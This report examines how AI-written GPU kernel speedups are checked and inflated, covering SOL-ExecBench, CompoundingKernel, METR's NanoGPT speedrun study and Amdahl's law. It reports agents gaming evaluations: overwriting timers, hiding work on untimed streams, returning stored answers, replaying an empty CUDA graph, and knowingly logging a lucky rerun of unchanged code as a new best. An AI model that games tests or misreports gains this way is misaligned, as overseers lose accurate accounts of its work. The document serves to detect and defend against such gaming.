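Some false speedups are physically impossible and can be identified with simple arithmetic. Suppose a kernel multiplies two 4096×4096 matrices of 16-bit BF16 numbers on an H100. Each of the 16.8 million entries in the result takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, for a total of roughly 137 billion operations. The chip can perform at most about 989 trillion of these per second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds. The kernel must also read two matrices and write a third. At two bytes per number, that is about 101 million bytes, which take at least 0.030 milliseconds to move at 3.35 terabytes per second.

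A GPU can calculate and move data at the same time, so the speed-of-light bound is the larger of the two times, not their sum:

bound = max(operations ÷ peak arithmetic rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth)

Here the bound is 0.139 milliseconds. Anyone who reports 0.05 milliseconds for this multiplication has made a mistake or timed a kernel that skips work. The bound also limits the speedup, so if PyTorch takes 0.20 milliseconds, a correct kernel can be at most 1.44 times as fast.

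Wafer, a startup that works on AI-written kernels, identified an incorrect kernel because its running time was impossibly short. The kernel was meant to multiply matrices and apply a softmax on AMD's MI300X chip. It used more memory than the chip allowed, so it read uninitialised data and returned garbage after 0.020 milliseconds. The garbage passed the output check because correct values were around 0.00006 and the tolerance was 0.001. Wafer's post puts the implied speed at roughly 1,000 times the chip's peak, which looks like a mistake. The multiplication needs about 69 billion operations, which would take at least 0.42 milliseconds at AMD's published peak of about 163 trillion operations per second. The implied speed was therefore about 21 times the peak, which is still impossible.

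The bound doesn't help detect a false result that is still slower than the limit. In the H100 example, a kernel that skips a quarter of the work might finish in 0.15 milliseconds instead of 0.20, and that 1.33× speedup would look possible.

Larger tasks leave much more room for this. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes the tool that calculates the bounds for SOL-ExecBench, compares PyTorch's ordinary running times on KernelBench with the hardware limit. On average, the limit allows a speedup of 4.3× on Level 1, 21.6× on Level 2 and 54.6× on Level 3. DeepReinforce first published a false average speedup of 50.8× for Level 3, which is below 54.6×, so the average alone would not have looked impossible.

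Kernels that don't cheat can also run faster than SOLAR's bound. SOLAR calculates the bound from the sizes of the inputs and ignores their values, so it can't account for a shortcut that depends on those values, such as the one for KernelBench's diagonal matrix task. NVIDIA treats a time below the bound as a reason to inspect both the kernel and the bound.

### NVIDIA's SOL-ExecBench

NVIDIA released SOL-ExecBench, a kernel benchmark for its B200 chip, in March 2026. A language model extracted 7,400 pieces of computation from 124 AI models for text, images, audio and video, and NVIDIA narrowed these down to 235 problems. Most come with 16 input sizes, so a kernel that works at only one size fails. Forty-six of the problems are backward passes, which METR's 2025 study of kernels left out. Before the release, NVIDIA had an agent attempt every candidate problem and dropped those where it found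 a loophole.

*SOL-ExecBench* replaces the speedup with a score based on the bound:

SOL Score = (T_b − T_SOL) ÷ [(T_k − T_SOL) + (T_b − T_SOL)]

Here T_b is the baseline's running time, T_k is the new kernel's and T_SOL is the bound. If the baseline takes 100 microseconds and the bound is 50, a kernel that takes 100 microseconds scores 0.5, one that takes 75 scores 0.67, and one that reaches the bound scores 1. A kernel with wrong output scores 0.

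The score corrects for wasteful reference code. In NVIDIA's comparison, the speedup of its agents' kernels over the plain PyTorch reference had almost no correlation with how close they came to the hardware bound (0.10 on a logarithmic scale). A kernel could be 10 times faster than PyTorch and still more than 10 times slower than the hardware allows.

For the baseline in the formula, NVIDIA had agents optimise the plain reference code using only PyTorch and standard Python packages, and kept the fastest valid version for each problem. It publishes the baseline's running times but not its code. This baseline is much harder to beat than KernelBench's original one, though it still isn't the best kernel an expert could write by hand.

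The verifier runs every submission in a separate process at a fixed clock speed and clears the chip's cache before each timed run. It sets the tolerance separately for each problem by running the reference many times and adding a 25% margin to the observed error. According to Sarkar, the tolerance on older benchmarks is typically 10 to 1,000 times looser than the kernel's measured error.

Even so, NVIDIA's own agents tried to cheat often. Its checks rejected 589 of roughly 4,060 submissions:

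| Exploit | Rejected | Share of submissions | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating at lower precision than the task specifies | 259 | 6.4% | Tighter tolerances |
| Overwriting the functions that report the running time | 134 | 3.3% | Checking that those functions are unchanged |
| Moving work to a stream the timer doesn't follow | 100 | 2.5% | A ban on extra streams |
| Returning a stored answer | 67 | 1.6% | New copies of the inputs, at new addresses |
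| Other | 29 | 0.7% | Repeated random tests, thread counts and code review by a language model |
| **Total** | **589** | **14.5%** | |

Nearly half of these are precision cases, and it is debatable whether those count as cheating. Without them, the rate is about 8%. Neither figure includes exploits that NVIDIA missed.

One exploit NVIDIA caught shows how hard cheating can be to spot. The submission used a CUDA graph, which records kernel launches and replays them later. During recording, it ran the calculation on a stream that the graph wasn't recording, which left the correct answer in memory but the graph empty. The output check passed, and each timed replay ran the empty graph.

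NVIDIA has continued to repair the verifier. doubleAI's *WarpSpeed Approaches Speed of Light on Blackwell* (2026) reports that by May NVIDIA had replaced the timer with one that records work on every stream. SOL-ExecBench combines the kinds of checks that Sakana's robust-kbench and the contest defence KernelGuard use, and it also controls the machine.

### The strongest result so far

The Amazon team's system, CompoundingKernel, used Claude Opus 5.5 for all its agents and ran more than a thousand agent sessions at once. Each search began with the PyTorch definition of a problem. The agents timed kernels on Amazon's own B200 chips and never saw an official score.

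Dumoulin's team submitted kernels for 209 problems to public leaderboards, including the kind that Databricks claimed to top in July. NVIDIA's site marked every kernel correct and measured a geometric mean speedup of 4.40× over its optimised baseline, with a median of 3.78×. Only two kernels were slower than the baseline, at 0.96× and 0.30×. The benchmark's top result in April was Cursor's 1.38×, with 63% of its kernels faster than the baseline. In May, doubleAI reported a 2.24× speedup, with 90% of its kernels faster. The three results aren't strictly comparable, because CompoundingKernel's 4.40× average leaves out 26 problems that the others include, and NVIDIA may update its baseline.

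This result avoids most of the faults of the 2025 claims. NVIDIA did the timing, the baseline is strong, and the gain doesn't depend on a few extreme kernels. The largest speedup, 1,062×, is suspiciously high even if the site accepted it, but leaving that kernel out would lower the average only to about 4.29×. If exploits had inflated ten of the 209 speedups tenfold, correcting them would still leave an average of about 3.9×.

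The reported speedup for the same kernels could have been more than twice as large without any cheating. Their average speedup over all 235 problems was 11.2× when measured on Amazon's chips against torch.compile, but 4.47× on NVIDIA's basis (using Amazon's timings for the 26 problems outside the public boards). Amazon's chips ran at a higher clock speed, which accounts for a factor of about 1.19, and torch.compile was about 2.11 times slower than NVIDIA's baseline.

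The 4.40× speedup is also partly due to the chip being new. The B200 has instructions for fast low-precision arithmetic that standard libraries don't yet use for most combined operations, so a kernel that uses them has an easy advantage. CompoundingKernel averaged 9.19× on the 33 problems that use very low precision, compared with 4.04× on single operations and 3.62× on longer sequences. The advantage will probably shrink as the libraries adopt these instructions.

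The speed-of-light bound can't confirm the result, because the Amazon kernels are still much slower than the bound. According to NVIDIA's site, a perfect kernel would be about 10 times as fast as the baseline on both the single operations and the longer sequences. That leaves the Amazon kernels around 2.5 to 2.8 times slower than the bound on average, so a false kernel could be twice as fast as a typical one without exceeding it.

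### Kernels that pass but are still wrong

Amazon's team ran tougher tests than NVIDIA requires, and these give a rough idea of what the official test misses. When a search found a new best kernel, a program usually tried it on sizes outside the benchmark and on extreme values. All the kernels it tried had already passed the benchmark's correctness test. On the tougher tests, 95.9% passed and 1.8% failed outright.

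One of the failures had reached a 5.73× speedup on a backward pass by rounding some numbers to 16 bits, and its error grew on larger inputs. A corrected version was only 4.17× faster, but further search from there eventually reached 15.20×. On another problem, a kernel with a 1.62× speedup overflowed on extreme inputs, and rejecting it lowered the team's best result at the time to about 0.48×.

NVIDIA's site also accepted a kernel that broke Amazon's rules. The kernel contained several versions of the same calculation and, when it first ran, timed them to choose the fastest. Ordinary software often does this, but Amazon's team classed it as reward hacking because the kernel measured itself during the test. An agent noticed the problem, and a replacement without the timing step scored slightly higher (0.932, up from 0.927). So the site's checks had missed the timing step, but the step hadn't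 inflated the score.

Reading the code would catch more of these cases, as it did with the kernel behind CUDA-L1's 120× result. At Amazon, a kernel that fell back on a library passed every automatic check but was rejected in code review, and the team's remaining kernel for that problem is the one at 0.30×. But CompoundingKernel's programs have a median length of about 7,000 lines, and the team says agents write them faster than people can audit them. The team plans to publish all 235 programs, which would at least let outsiders test them.

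Competitors have an incentive to look for faults in each other's kernels. In a post comparing its kernels with Cursor's, doubleAI attributed Cursor's largest lead to reward hacks. Because doubleAI sells a similar system, its accusation is weak evidence about how common such hacks are. doubleAI also noted that both companies optimised against NVIDIA's verifiers, so a gap in those verifiers could have helped either of them.

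Outside SOL-ExecBench, a much stricter audit found far more defects. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) applies twelve tests, several of which don't depend on how much rounding error is allowed. For example, a kernel fails if it crashes or gives a different answer on each run. Of 2,638 kernels that another public system had accepted, 39.5% failed at least one test of this kind.

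That percentage isn't the rate of false speedups, because a kernel with the most common defect may still be right on all normal inputs and as fast as its developer reported. The defect is returning an ordinary number where the correct result is infinity or "not a number", the marker that computers use for an undefined result. This matters in training, where engineers use undefined results as a warning that something has gone wrong. Without that warning, the run continues with corrupted data.

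Strict checks can also reject good kernels. Agarwal and colleagues found ten measurement errors in their own 19 experiments, and two of the errors had hidden real speedups. One error was that the new kernel started with different random weights from the reference, so their outputs could not match. They found four of the errors by running a hand-written kernel they knew to be correct through the whole test. If a developer reports a check like this, readers have some reason to trust the failures as well as the passes.

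A mathematical proof could in principle settle whether a kernel is correct for every input. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) proposes formal verification because tests can miss indexing errors and races, in which the answer depends on which thread finishes first. Verification tools aren't ready for the newest chips. Dumoulin's team looked for a verification tool before its run and found none that could model the B200's main matrix instructions. The best candidate covered about 16% of the problems.

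### Testing kernels inside working software

Another way to make cheating harder is to put the kernel into the software that would use it and time the whole program. A kernel that skips its work will then usually spoil the AI model's answers, and one that only lowers its own measured time won't make the program faster.

*RealisticTritonBench* does this with 31 tasks from PyTorch and two programs that run language models, vLLM and SGLang. Each task is based on a maintainer-approved change to a kernel written in Triton, a Python-like language for GPUs. The AI agent receives a description of the change and relevant parts of the code, and its kernel then replaces the original. To succeed, the kernel must do as well as the human version on the project's unit tests (small checks of individual functions) without making the model less accurate. It must also reach at least 0.98× the human version's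 speed on both the wait for the first token and the time for each later one.

Five models each attempted all 31 tasks, making 155 attempts. In 67 of these the kernel passed every unit test, but only 29 attempts (18.7%) succeeded overall. More than half of the kernels that a conventional test would have accepted therefore made the model less accurate or the program slower. The best model, Qwen3.5, succeeded on 8 tasks, and GPT-5.4 succeeded on 5. Agents succeeded in 23% of attempts to optimise an existing Triton kernel, but in only 5% of attempts to write a new one.

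Speeds averaged 1.06× the baseline for the first token and 0.96× for later ones. That baseline already included the human expert's improvement, so a kernel at 1× matched work that the project's reviewers had approved. The averages include only kernels that passed every unit test, and GPT-5.4's 1.375× for the first token comes from just a few cases.

The accuracy test may have been too strict. On average, only 47.65% of the kernels that passed the unit tests kept the model's accuracy from falling. But a correct kernel can round numbers slightly differently, which may raise or lower a benchmark score by chance. If the test allowed little margin for this, it would have failed nearly half of the harmless kernels.

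These results are also already old. All five models date from December 2025 to March 2026, and they worked with a simple agent program on RTX 3090s, consumer chips from 2020. CompoundingKernel's agents used a much newer model, and each search could build on an archive of earlier attempts. The low success rate is therefore poor evidence about what the best agents can do now. The drop from 67 passes to 29 is more informative, because both counts come from testing the same kernels.

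Nobody has yet reported such a test for CompoundingKernel. Dumoulin's team plans to put the kernels into software that serves language models and measure the effect on the whole program. The team expects a smaller gain than the individual kernels' speedups, because that software already uses well-tuned libraries.

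## How repeated attempts and selective reporting inflate gains

A correct kernel that passes every check can still have an inflated speedup if its developer measured it many times and published the best result. Running times vary slightly from run to run, so anyone who tries many versions and keeps the fastest is selecting for luck as well as good code.

### The best of many equal runs

Suppose an agent times the same code 160 times without changing it. If the noise is normally distributed, the fastest run will on average be about 2.7 standard deviations below the mean. If the standard deviation is 1% of the mean, the code will seem to have become about 2.7% faster. Much of this effect appears after only a few attempts, since the best of 10 runs is on average about 1.5 standard deviations below the mean, and the best of 10,000 is only about 3.9 below.

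In a session that Anthropic describes, Claude Mythos Preview produced an apparent gain by rerunning identical code. After it had finished optimising, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on unchanged code and with names such as "grind" and "finalgrind". Its notes gave a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds, yet it recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST", an improvement of 1.4% over the median. The notes also contain the phrase "same code, lucky measurement", so the model did not do this by mistake.

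Anthropic puts the record at about two standard deviations from the median, less extreme than the 2.7 expected for the best of 160 equivalent runs. Some of the experiments weren't reruns, which may explain part of the difference. Timing noise is also usually lopsided, since an interruption can make a run much slower but nothing can make it much faster. The 2.7 figure assumes normally distributed noise, so it may overstate the effect of luck.

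An error of 1.4% hardly matters for a kernel with a speedup of 2×. METR's 2025 kernel study kept the best of up to 300 attempts per problem, but if its measurements had 1% noise, luck would have added only about 3% to its average speedup of 1.81×. Such errors matter a lot when the gain is small. For example, Anthropic's two best kernel scores differ by only about 1%, and code that experts have already tuned may improve by only 1% at a time.

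Usually the versions do differ in speed, so part of the winner's lead is real. If both the true speeds and the noise follow normal distributions, the real part is on average:

real share of the lead = s² ÷ (s² + m²)

where s is the standard deviation of the true speeds and m is that of the measurement noise. If the true speeds vary by 0.5% and the noise is 1%, the share is 0.2, so a winner that looks 3% faster than the average version is really about 0.6% faster. Averaging 16 runs of each version would cut the noise to 0.25% and raise the share to 0.8.

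### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026 METR tested how far agents could improve code that people had already optimised heavily, then remeasured their results. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model on eight H100 chips to a fixed validation loss, a measure of its error on text it hasn't trained on, as fast as possible. Contributors may write new kernels or change the model and the training method. Between May 2024 and March 2026 they cut the time from about 45 minutes to 85.56 seconds.

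METR's expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out, while people keep finding more. If people need $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and an agent finds 1% for $1,000 but nothing after that, the horizon is $2,500. The agent is usually better value below that budget, and the person is above it.

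To estimate the human cost, METR interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 142 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind the speedrun's other records from their code and discussions. The model's estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1%, which METR rounded to $2,500. The two estimates of hours are fairly close, but they aren't independent because METR used the interviews to correct the model's estimates.

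METR then ran six models once each, starting from the March record. Each run was limited to five days and $10,000, including the agent's experiments on 32 H100s. The agents could time a solution as often as they liked, and METR told them to confirm promising solutions by running each one eight times. Even so, each agent's running best score overstated its progress.

After the runs, METR took at least 40 more timings of every solution with a claimed improvement. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had both seemed to improve the code, but the new timings showed no speedup from either, so their horizons were $0. The other four models had made real gains, with horizons from $600 to $3,300. Opus 4.8 did best, with an improvement of about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. At METR's rate, a person with the full $10,000 would have achieved about 4%.

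Some of the real gains were of little use to anyone else. The speedrun's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' changes fit to merge into the shared code. Those changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, so counting only them reduces the improvements to roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The horizons don't include this reduction.

The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the code that loads training data, which fixed a problem the model had found by studying how long each training step took. But the maintainer described most of the agents' work as "fiddling with knobs". GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions, largely different combinations of a few settings. If all 650 were equally good, luck alone would put the best result about 3.1 standard deviations from the mean. One rejected change continued training until the loss happened to touch the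 target and then stopped, which METR considers a form of reward hacking.

METR is open about how uncertain the human cost is, and thinks it is probably too low. The estimate leaves out the research papers that contributors drew on and the time they spent thinking or talking about ideas. One contributor put this background work at about 500 hours in a year, whereas METR's estimate for all contributors over two years is only 1,650 hours. The horizon depends heavily on this figure:

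| Model | Gain on fresh measurement | Horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $2,500 | $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $120 | $3,300 | $14,400 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $160 | $2,300 | $9,400 |

The $14,400 is more than METR spent on any run, so it must assume that the agent would have found nothing further.

METR also thinks its scaffold was inefficient. The agents had constant access to the 32 chips, and in most runs experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost. METR still expects that a cheaper scaffold would barely change the horizons, and its figures support this. If the agents' costs fell to a quarter, the new horizon would be a quarter of the one in the last column. For Opus 4.8 that is $3,600, hardly more than the original $3,300. This holds only if the agents don't use the savings to find further improvements.

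The horizons are probably out of date, though. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a larger experiment in August that included all three. The company, which sells computing for AI, ran 18 models on another version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of seconds. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the starting code and the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. However, the agents started far behind the record, where there was more left to gain, and none invented a fundamentally new method.

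### Failed attempts that nobody publishes

Luck can also inflate reported gains when people decide which results to publish. Suppose 20 teams each spend $10,000 on agents, and only one finds a 1% improvement. If only that team publishes, readers will think agents can find a 1% improvement for $10,000, when the teams spent $200,000 in total. The improvement may not even be real. If none of the 20 teams has found a real improvement and each applies a test with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false success is 64%.

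METR discussed this problem in April 2026 in a note on the NanoGPT speedrun. Of the 77 records up to March, four credited an AI agent alongside a human. Two of the four were for kernel work, in which Intology's Locus fused several steps of the loss calculation and Aster Lab's agent improved how kernels access memory. Dualverse AI's Station found that the compiled code had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug people had missed for months.

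The four records were real improvements, but nobody disclosed how many attempts had failed, how much compute the agents had used or how closely people had directed them. The records therefore show that agents can contribute, but give little evidence of how often they do or how much compute and human direction they need. METR rated all four ideas as fairly shallow, though similar to recent human contributions.

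Failed attempts are a large part of the cost for people too. The contributors METR interviewed spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, and the $2,500 figure includes much of that time. Comparing that figure with the cost of only an agent's successful run would make the agent look far cheaper than it is.

In August METR examined seven long-running public measures of progress, including the NanoGPT speedrun, the chess program Stockfish and a contest to compress Wikipedia text. It found no clear acceleration in any of them, though optimisation as a whole should have sped up by now if the published successes were typical. METR called this "somewhat of a puzzle", because one research team had reported in January that its AI system set new records on all five optimisation problems it tried.

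Selective reporting may explain part of the puzzle, but the seven measures are weak evidence. Only two include a record credited to AI, and the Wikipedia contest has had no new record since October 2023. But progress on NanoGPT picked up in late 2025, and METR says this might reflect AI help that contributors didn't mention. AI companies may also be keeping some gains secret. So published results probably overstate what a typical agent run achieves, but may understate what the companies have achieved in total.

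### How to remove the luck

The simplest remedy is to time the winner again and discard the timings used to select it. The new average is as likely to be too slow as too fast, and its error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs. METR's 40 runs cut the noise to about a sixth of a single run's. The 200 runs per solution in *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, a post about a similar contest for image classifiers, cut it to about a fourteenth. METR still kept the best of several re-timed solutions, so a little luck remains in its figures.

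The baseline also needs to be timed again on the same machine, because machines differ in speed. In one NanoGPT submission, the new code took 86.22 seconds on the contributor's machine, longer than the official record of 86.10 seconds. But the old code took 86.74 seconds on that machine. The maintainer verified the 0.52-second improvement and subtracted it from the official record.

It also helps to fix the number of runs in advance. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. For the August experiment, the company required exactly eight training runs with random seeds that the agent couldn't change. The mean loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the nominal target of 3.28. A method whose true mean loss was exactly 3.28 would pass by luck about once in a thousand tries, so an agent that made 100 independent claims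 with such a method would still have about a 10% chance of at least one false success.

Keeping the best of many attempts is legitimate if the developer reports every attempt and counts it toward the budget. According to METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, agents in its 2024 tests submitted solutions more than ten times as fast as human experts. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the reference solution, but a few were very good. METR also took the best score among several experts, and this score kept rising as their total time increased. Comparing an agent's best of 100 attempts with one expert's only attempt would hide that improvement.

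Prime Intellect's August results show why the number of attempts and the cost belong next to the score. The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, so lower is better. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives these figures for each model's best run:

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Experiments | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 811 | 8.7 |
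| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 292 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 427 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 963 | 6.1 |

Fable 5 finished 194 steps ahead of Opus 5, but it ran for three times as long. After 24 hours its lead was only 35 steps, while two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising one. If results are normally distributed, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps better than an average run. Prime Intellect disclosed all this, so readers can allow for it.

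When a report states how much compute a gain took, readers can judge whether the gain was worth having. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports an experiment in May in which agents did about 10,000 runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200 chips. The agents reached 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990 on the same version of the speedrun. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, this 2% reduction cost about $42,000.

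Researchers can also avoid selecting successes by deciding beforehand whose results will count. In the pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly assigned participants to use Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. The July study couldn't measure such a gain because its agents worked alone.

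## How much a faster kernel speeds up AI research

A kernel that really is twice as fast reduces a model's training time by less than half, because training also runs many other operations. Amdahl's law gives the overall speedup from the kernel's speedup and its share of the original training time.

Suppose a training run takes 100 hours and spends 20 of them in one kernel. If that kernel becomes twice as fast, the 20 hours shrink to 10 and the other 80 stay as they are, so the run takes 90 hours. In general, if a kernel takes up a share f of the running time and becomes s times as fast:

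new time ÷ old time = 1 − f + f/s

As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, but 1 − f stays the same. In the example, even an infinitely fast kernel would leave 80 hours of training, for an overall speedup of only 1.25×.

### AlphaEvolve's 1%

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that speeding up a matrix multiplication kernel by 23% cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The speedup came from a better way to divide a large multiplication into smaller ones, which the AlphaEvolve system found. In this system, Gemini models propose programs, an automatic test scores them, and the best ones become the starting point for new attempts.

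By Amdahl's law, making a kernel s times as fast cuts total training time by a fraction f × (1 − 1/s), where f is the share of training time originally spent in that kernel. AlphaEvolve made a Gemini kernel 1.23 times as fast and cut training time by 1%, which implies that f is about 5.3%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would therefore have cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%.

The 23% is slightly ambiguous. In VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, a DeepMind researcher describes it as an improvement in running time. If that means the kernel takes 23% less time, f is 4.3%. Rounding matters more, because a saving reported as 1% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put f between about 3% and 8%.

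Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from May, reports that the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest models, but it gives no new figure for Gemini's training time. Klarna's gain may not have come from kernels, and Google had probably already tuned Gemini's training much more thoroughly than Klarna had tuned its model's, so the earlier 1% figure for Gemini is more relevant to a frontier lab.

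### Converting a saving into days

Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less computing, so one can ask how long ordinary progress would take to deliver a 1% saving. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year:

days = 365 × ln(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ ln(g)

If AI efficiency improves 3× a year, a 1% saving equals 3.3 days of progress. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3× from the falling price of running open models, but AlphaEvolve saved training time, and training efficiency may improve at a different rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 6× a year, with a range from 1× (no progress) to 50×. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) estimates only 1.6× a year for models of fixed size trained on fixed data.

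*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines one estimate based on running models with three based on training them, and arrives at about 2.5× a year, with a range of roughly 1.5× to 7.5×. This is the best available replacement for 3× because it is recent and doesn't depend on a single method.

| Source | Efficiency gain per year | What a 1% saving is worth |
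|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6× | 7.8 days |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× | 4.0 days (range 1.8 to 8.7) |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 3.3 days |
| Ho and colleagues | 6× | 2.0 days |

AlphaEvolve's kernel was worth about four days of algorithmic progress, and an infinitely fast one would have been worth about three weeks. Both figures are rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some of these estimates by close to a factor of ten.

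Labs also progress by using more chips. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training compute for the most compute-intensive models has grown about 5× a year. Multiplying this by Tadepalli's 2.5× gives 12.5× a year, and at that rate a 1% saving equals only a day and a half of progress.

The four days are also a one-off gain, after which Google continues at the same pace as before. To make algorithmic progress 10% faster this way, AI would have to find about nine such savings every year, on top of those that engineers would have found anyway.

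### Many kernels, freed engineers and new designs

A training run uses many kernels, and AI can work on all of them. Suppose kernels take up 80% of training time and agents make every one 15% faster, which is roughly the lead that Google's MaxKernel had over experts on eight tasks. Training would then take about 10% less time, which is worth 44 days at Tadepalli's rate. Assuming a 15% gain on every kernel is generous, given how fragile MaxKernel's lead was.

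But *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a blog post from February 2026, argues that kernel optimisation always has a ceiling, because a chip can't exceed its peak arithmetic rate. If a lab already uses 60% of that peak, perfect kernels could run the same calculations at most 1.67× as fast. That one-time gain would equal nearly seven months of algorithmic progress.

New chips and new models create more room for improvement, though much of the work then goes into avoiding losses. In the post's example, a company buys more chips, and the extra communication between them lowers its use of the peak rate from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then write better code that restores the 60%, which makes training 1.5× faster, but anyone who had already counted the extra chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. The post was written by someone with no experience of training language models,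 but the ceiling follows from arithmetic. Gundlach also finds that software gains look fairly minor next to gains from needing fewer calculations.

Faster kernel writing also frees engineers. Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve cut the time needed to optimise a kernel from weeks of expert effort to days of automated experiments. But METR estimates that kernel work takes five engineer-years per model architecture, which is 0.5% of a year's work at a lab with 1,000 technical staff, so even automating all of it would free little labour. Freeing those engineers would matter more if they were unusually good at other work that few people can do.

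A faster kernel may help most by letting researchers try new model designs sooner. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the efficiency gains it measured (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to the switch from LSTMs, an older design, to transformers. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. If a few such changes produce most of the progress, getting the next one a month earlier would matter much more than a 1% saving.

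Nobody has measured how often the lack of a fast kernel delays a good design. The transformer took over language modelling before FlashAttention existed. However, there would be little record of designs that researchers abandoned because they ran slowly, so the transformer's success may make missing kernels seem like less of an obstacle than they are.

### Does Amdahl's law limit AI research as a whole?

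Some sceptics apply Amdahl's law to research itself. If AI speeds up some tasks and leaves others as slow as before, the slow tasks soon take up most of the time. AI 2027's forecast assigns progress multipliers of 5, 25, 250 and 2,000 to successively more capable AI systems. Under Amdahl's law, a multiplier of 250 is possible only if AI speeds up all but 0.4% of the work, and a multiplier of 2,000 only if it speeds up all but 0.05%.

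*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a blog post, argues that such complete acceleration is unlikely. AI research also includes collecting data, designing evaluations, managing training runs and testing safety, and some of these tasks will be harder to automate than others. Anthropic's April estimate of a multiplier below 2, despite a reported 4× gain in staff productivity, is consistent with this argument.

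AI 2027 had already answered this objection. Amdahl's law assumes a fixed amount of work, but choosing better experiments reduces the amount of work needed. AI 2027 imagines an AI that is brilliant at choosing experiments but doesn't help to carry them out. If carrying them out takes half of researchers' time, applying Amdahl's law would give a maximum multiplier of 2. But if each experiment the AI chooses is three times as informative, researchers could run as many experiments as before and make three times the progress.

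The blog post replies that AI research has too many different parts for one strength to make up for every weakness. It also describes choosing better experiments as an advanced skill that AI will probably acquire well after it can run experiments.

In the comments, one of the forecast's authors said the analysis accounted for bottlenecks but stressed that it was very uncertain. This author expects AI's abilities to be less uneven than the post assumes, and considers research taste, the judgement of what is worth trying, the key skill. The post's author then conceded that the Amdahl objection came mainly from misunderstanding the forecast's milestones. Another commenter had explained that the AI with a multiplier of 25 would probably have to match or beat the best people at nearly everything except vision. Such an AI would leave few slow tasks, so the remaining disagreement is about how soon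 it will exist.

For AI that can do only some of the tasks, Tadepalli's model shows what the two sides disagree about. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and let σ measure how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. Even with unlimited AI labour, research output could be at most this many times what people produce alone:

limit = (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

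If σ is 0, extra work on one task can't make up for anything, and the limit is the same as in Amdahl's law.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Limit if σ = 0 | Limit if σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2× | 5.9× |
| 90% | 10× | About 370× |

Tadepalli's main calculation uses σ = 0.61, but the simulations draw σ from the whole range from 0 to 0.83. Too little is known about σ for Amdahl's law to rule out AI 2027's multipliers or for the authors' reply to establish them.

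The model also suggests that a faster kernel can speed up research outside training. Labs increasingly use AI agents for research, and faster kernels let the same chips run more of them. In 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, a self-sustaining acceleration is limited more by the efficiency of AI labour than by the range of tasks AI can do. But that acceleration requires efficiency to keep growing, and kernel improvements eventually reach the hardware's limit.

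### TasteVal and the choice of experiments

A faster kernel lets the same experiment finish sooner, but it doesn't make the experiment more worthwhile. Kernel scores could still be a useful sign of research ability if models that write good kernels also choose good experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well 20 models choose experiments, using eight unpublished problems in areas such as fine-tuning and selecting training data. The tested model designs each experiment and interprets the results, while a separate model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. This keeps the tested model's coding skill, including any skill with kernels, mostly out of the score.

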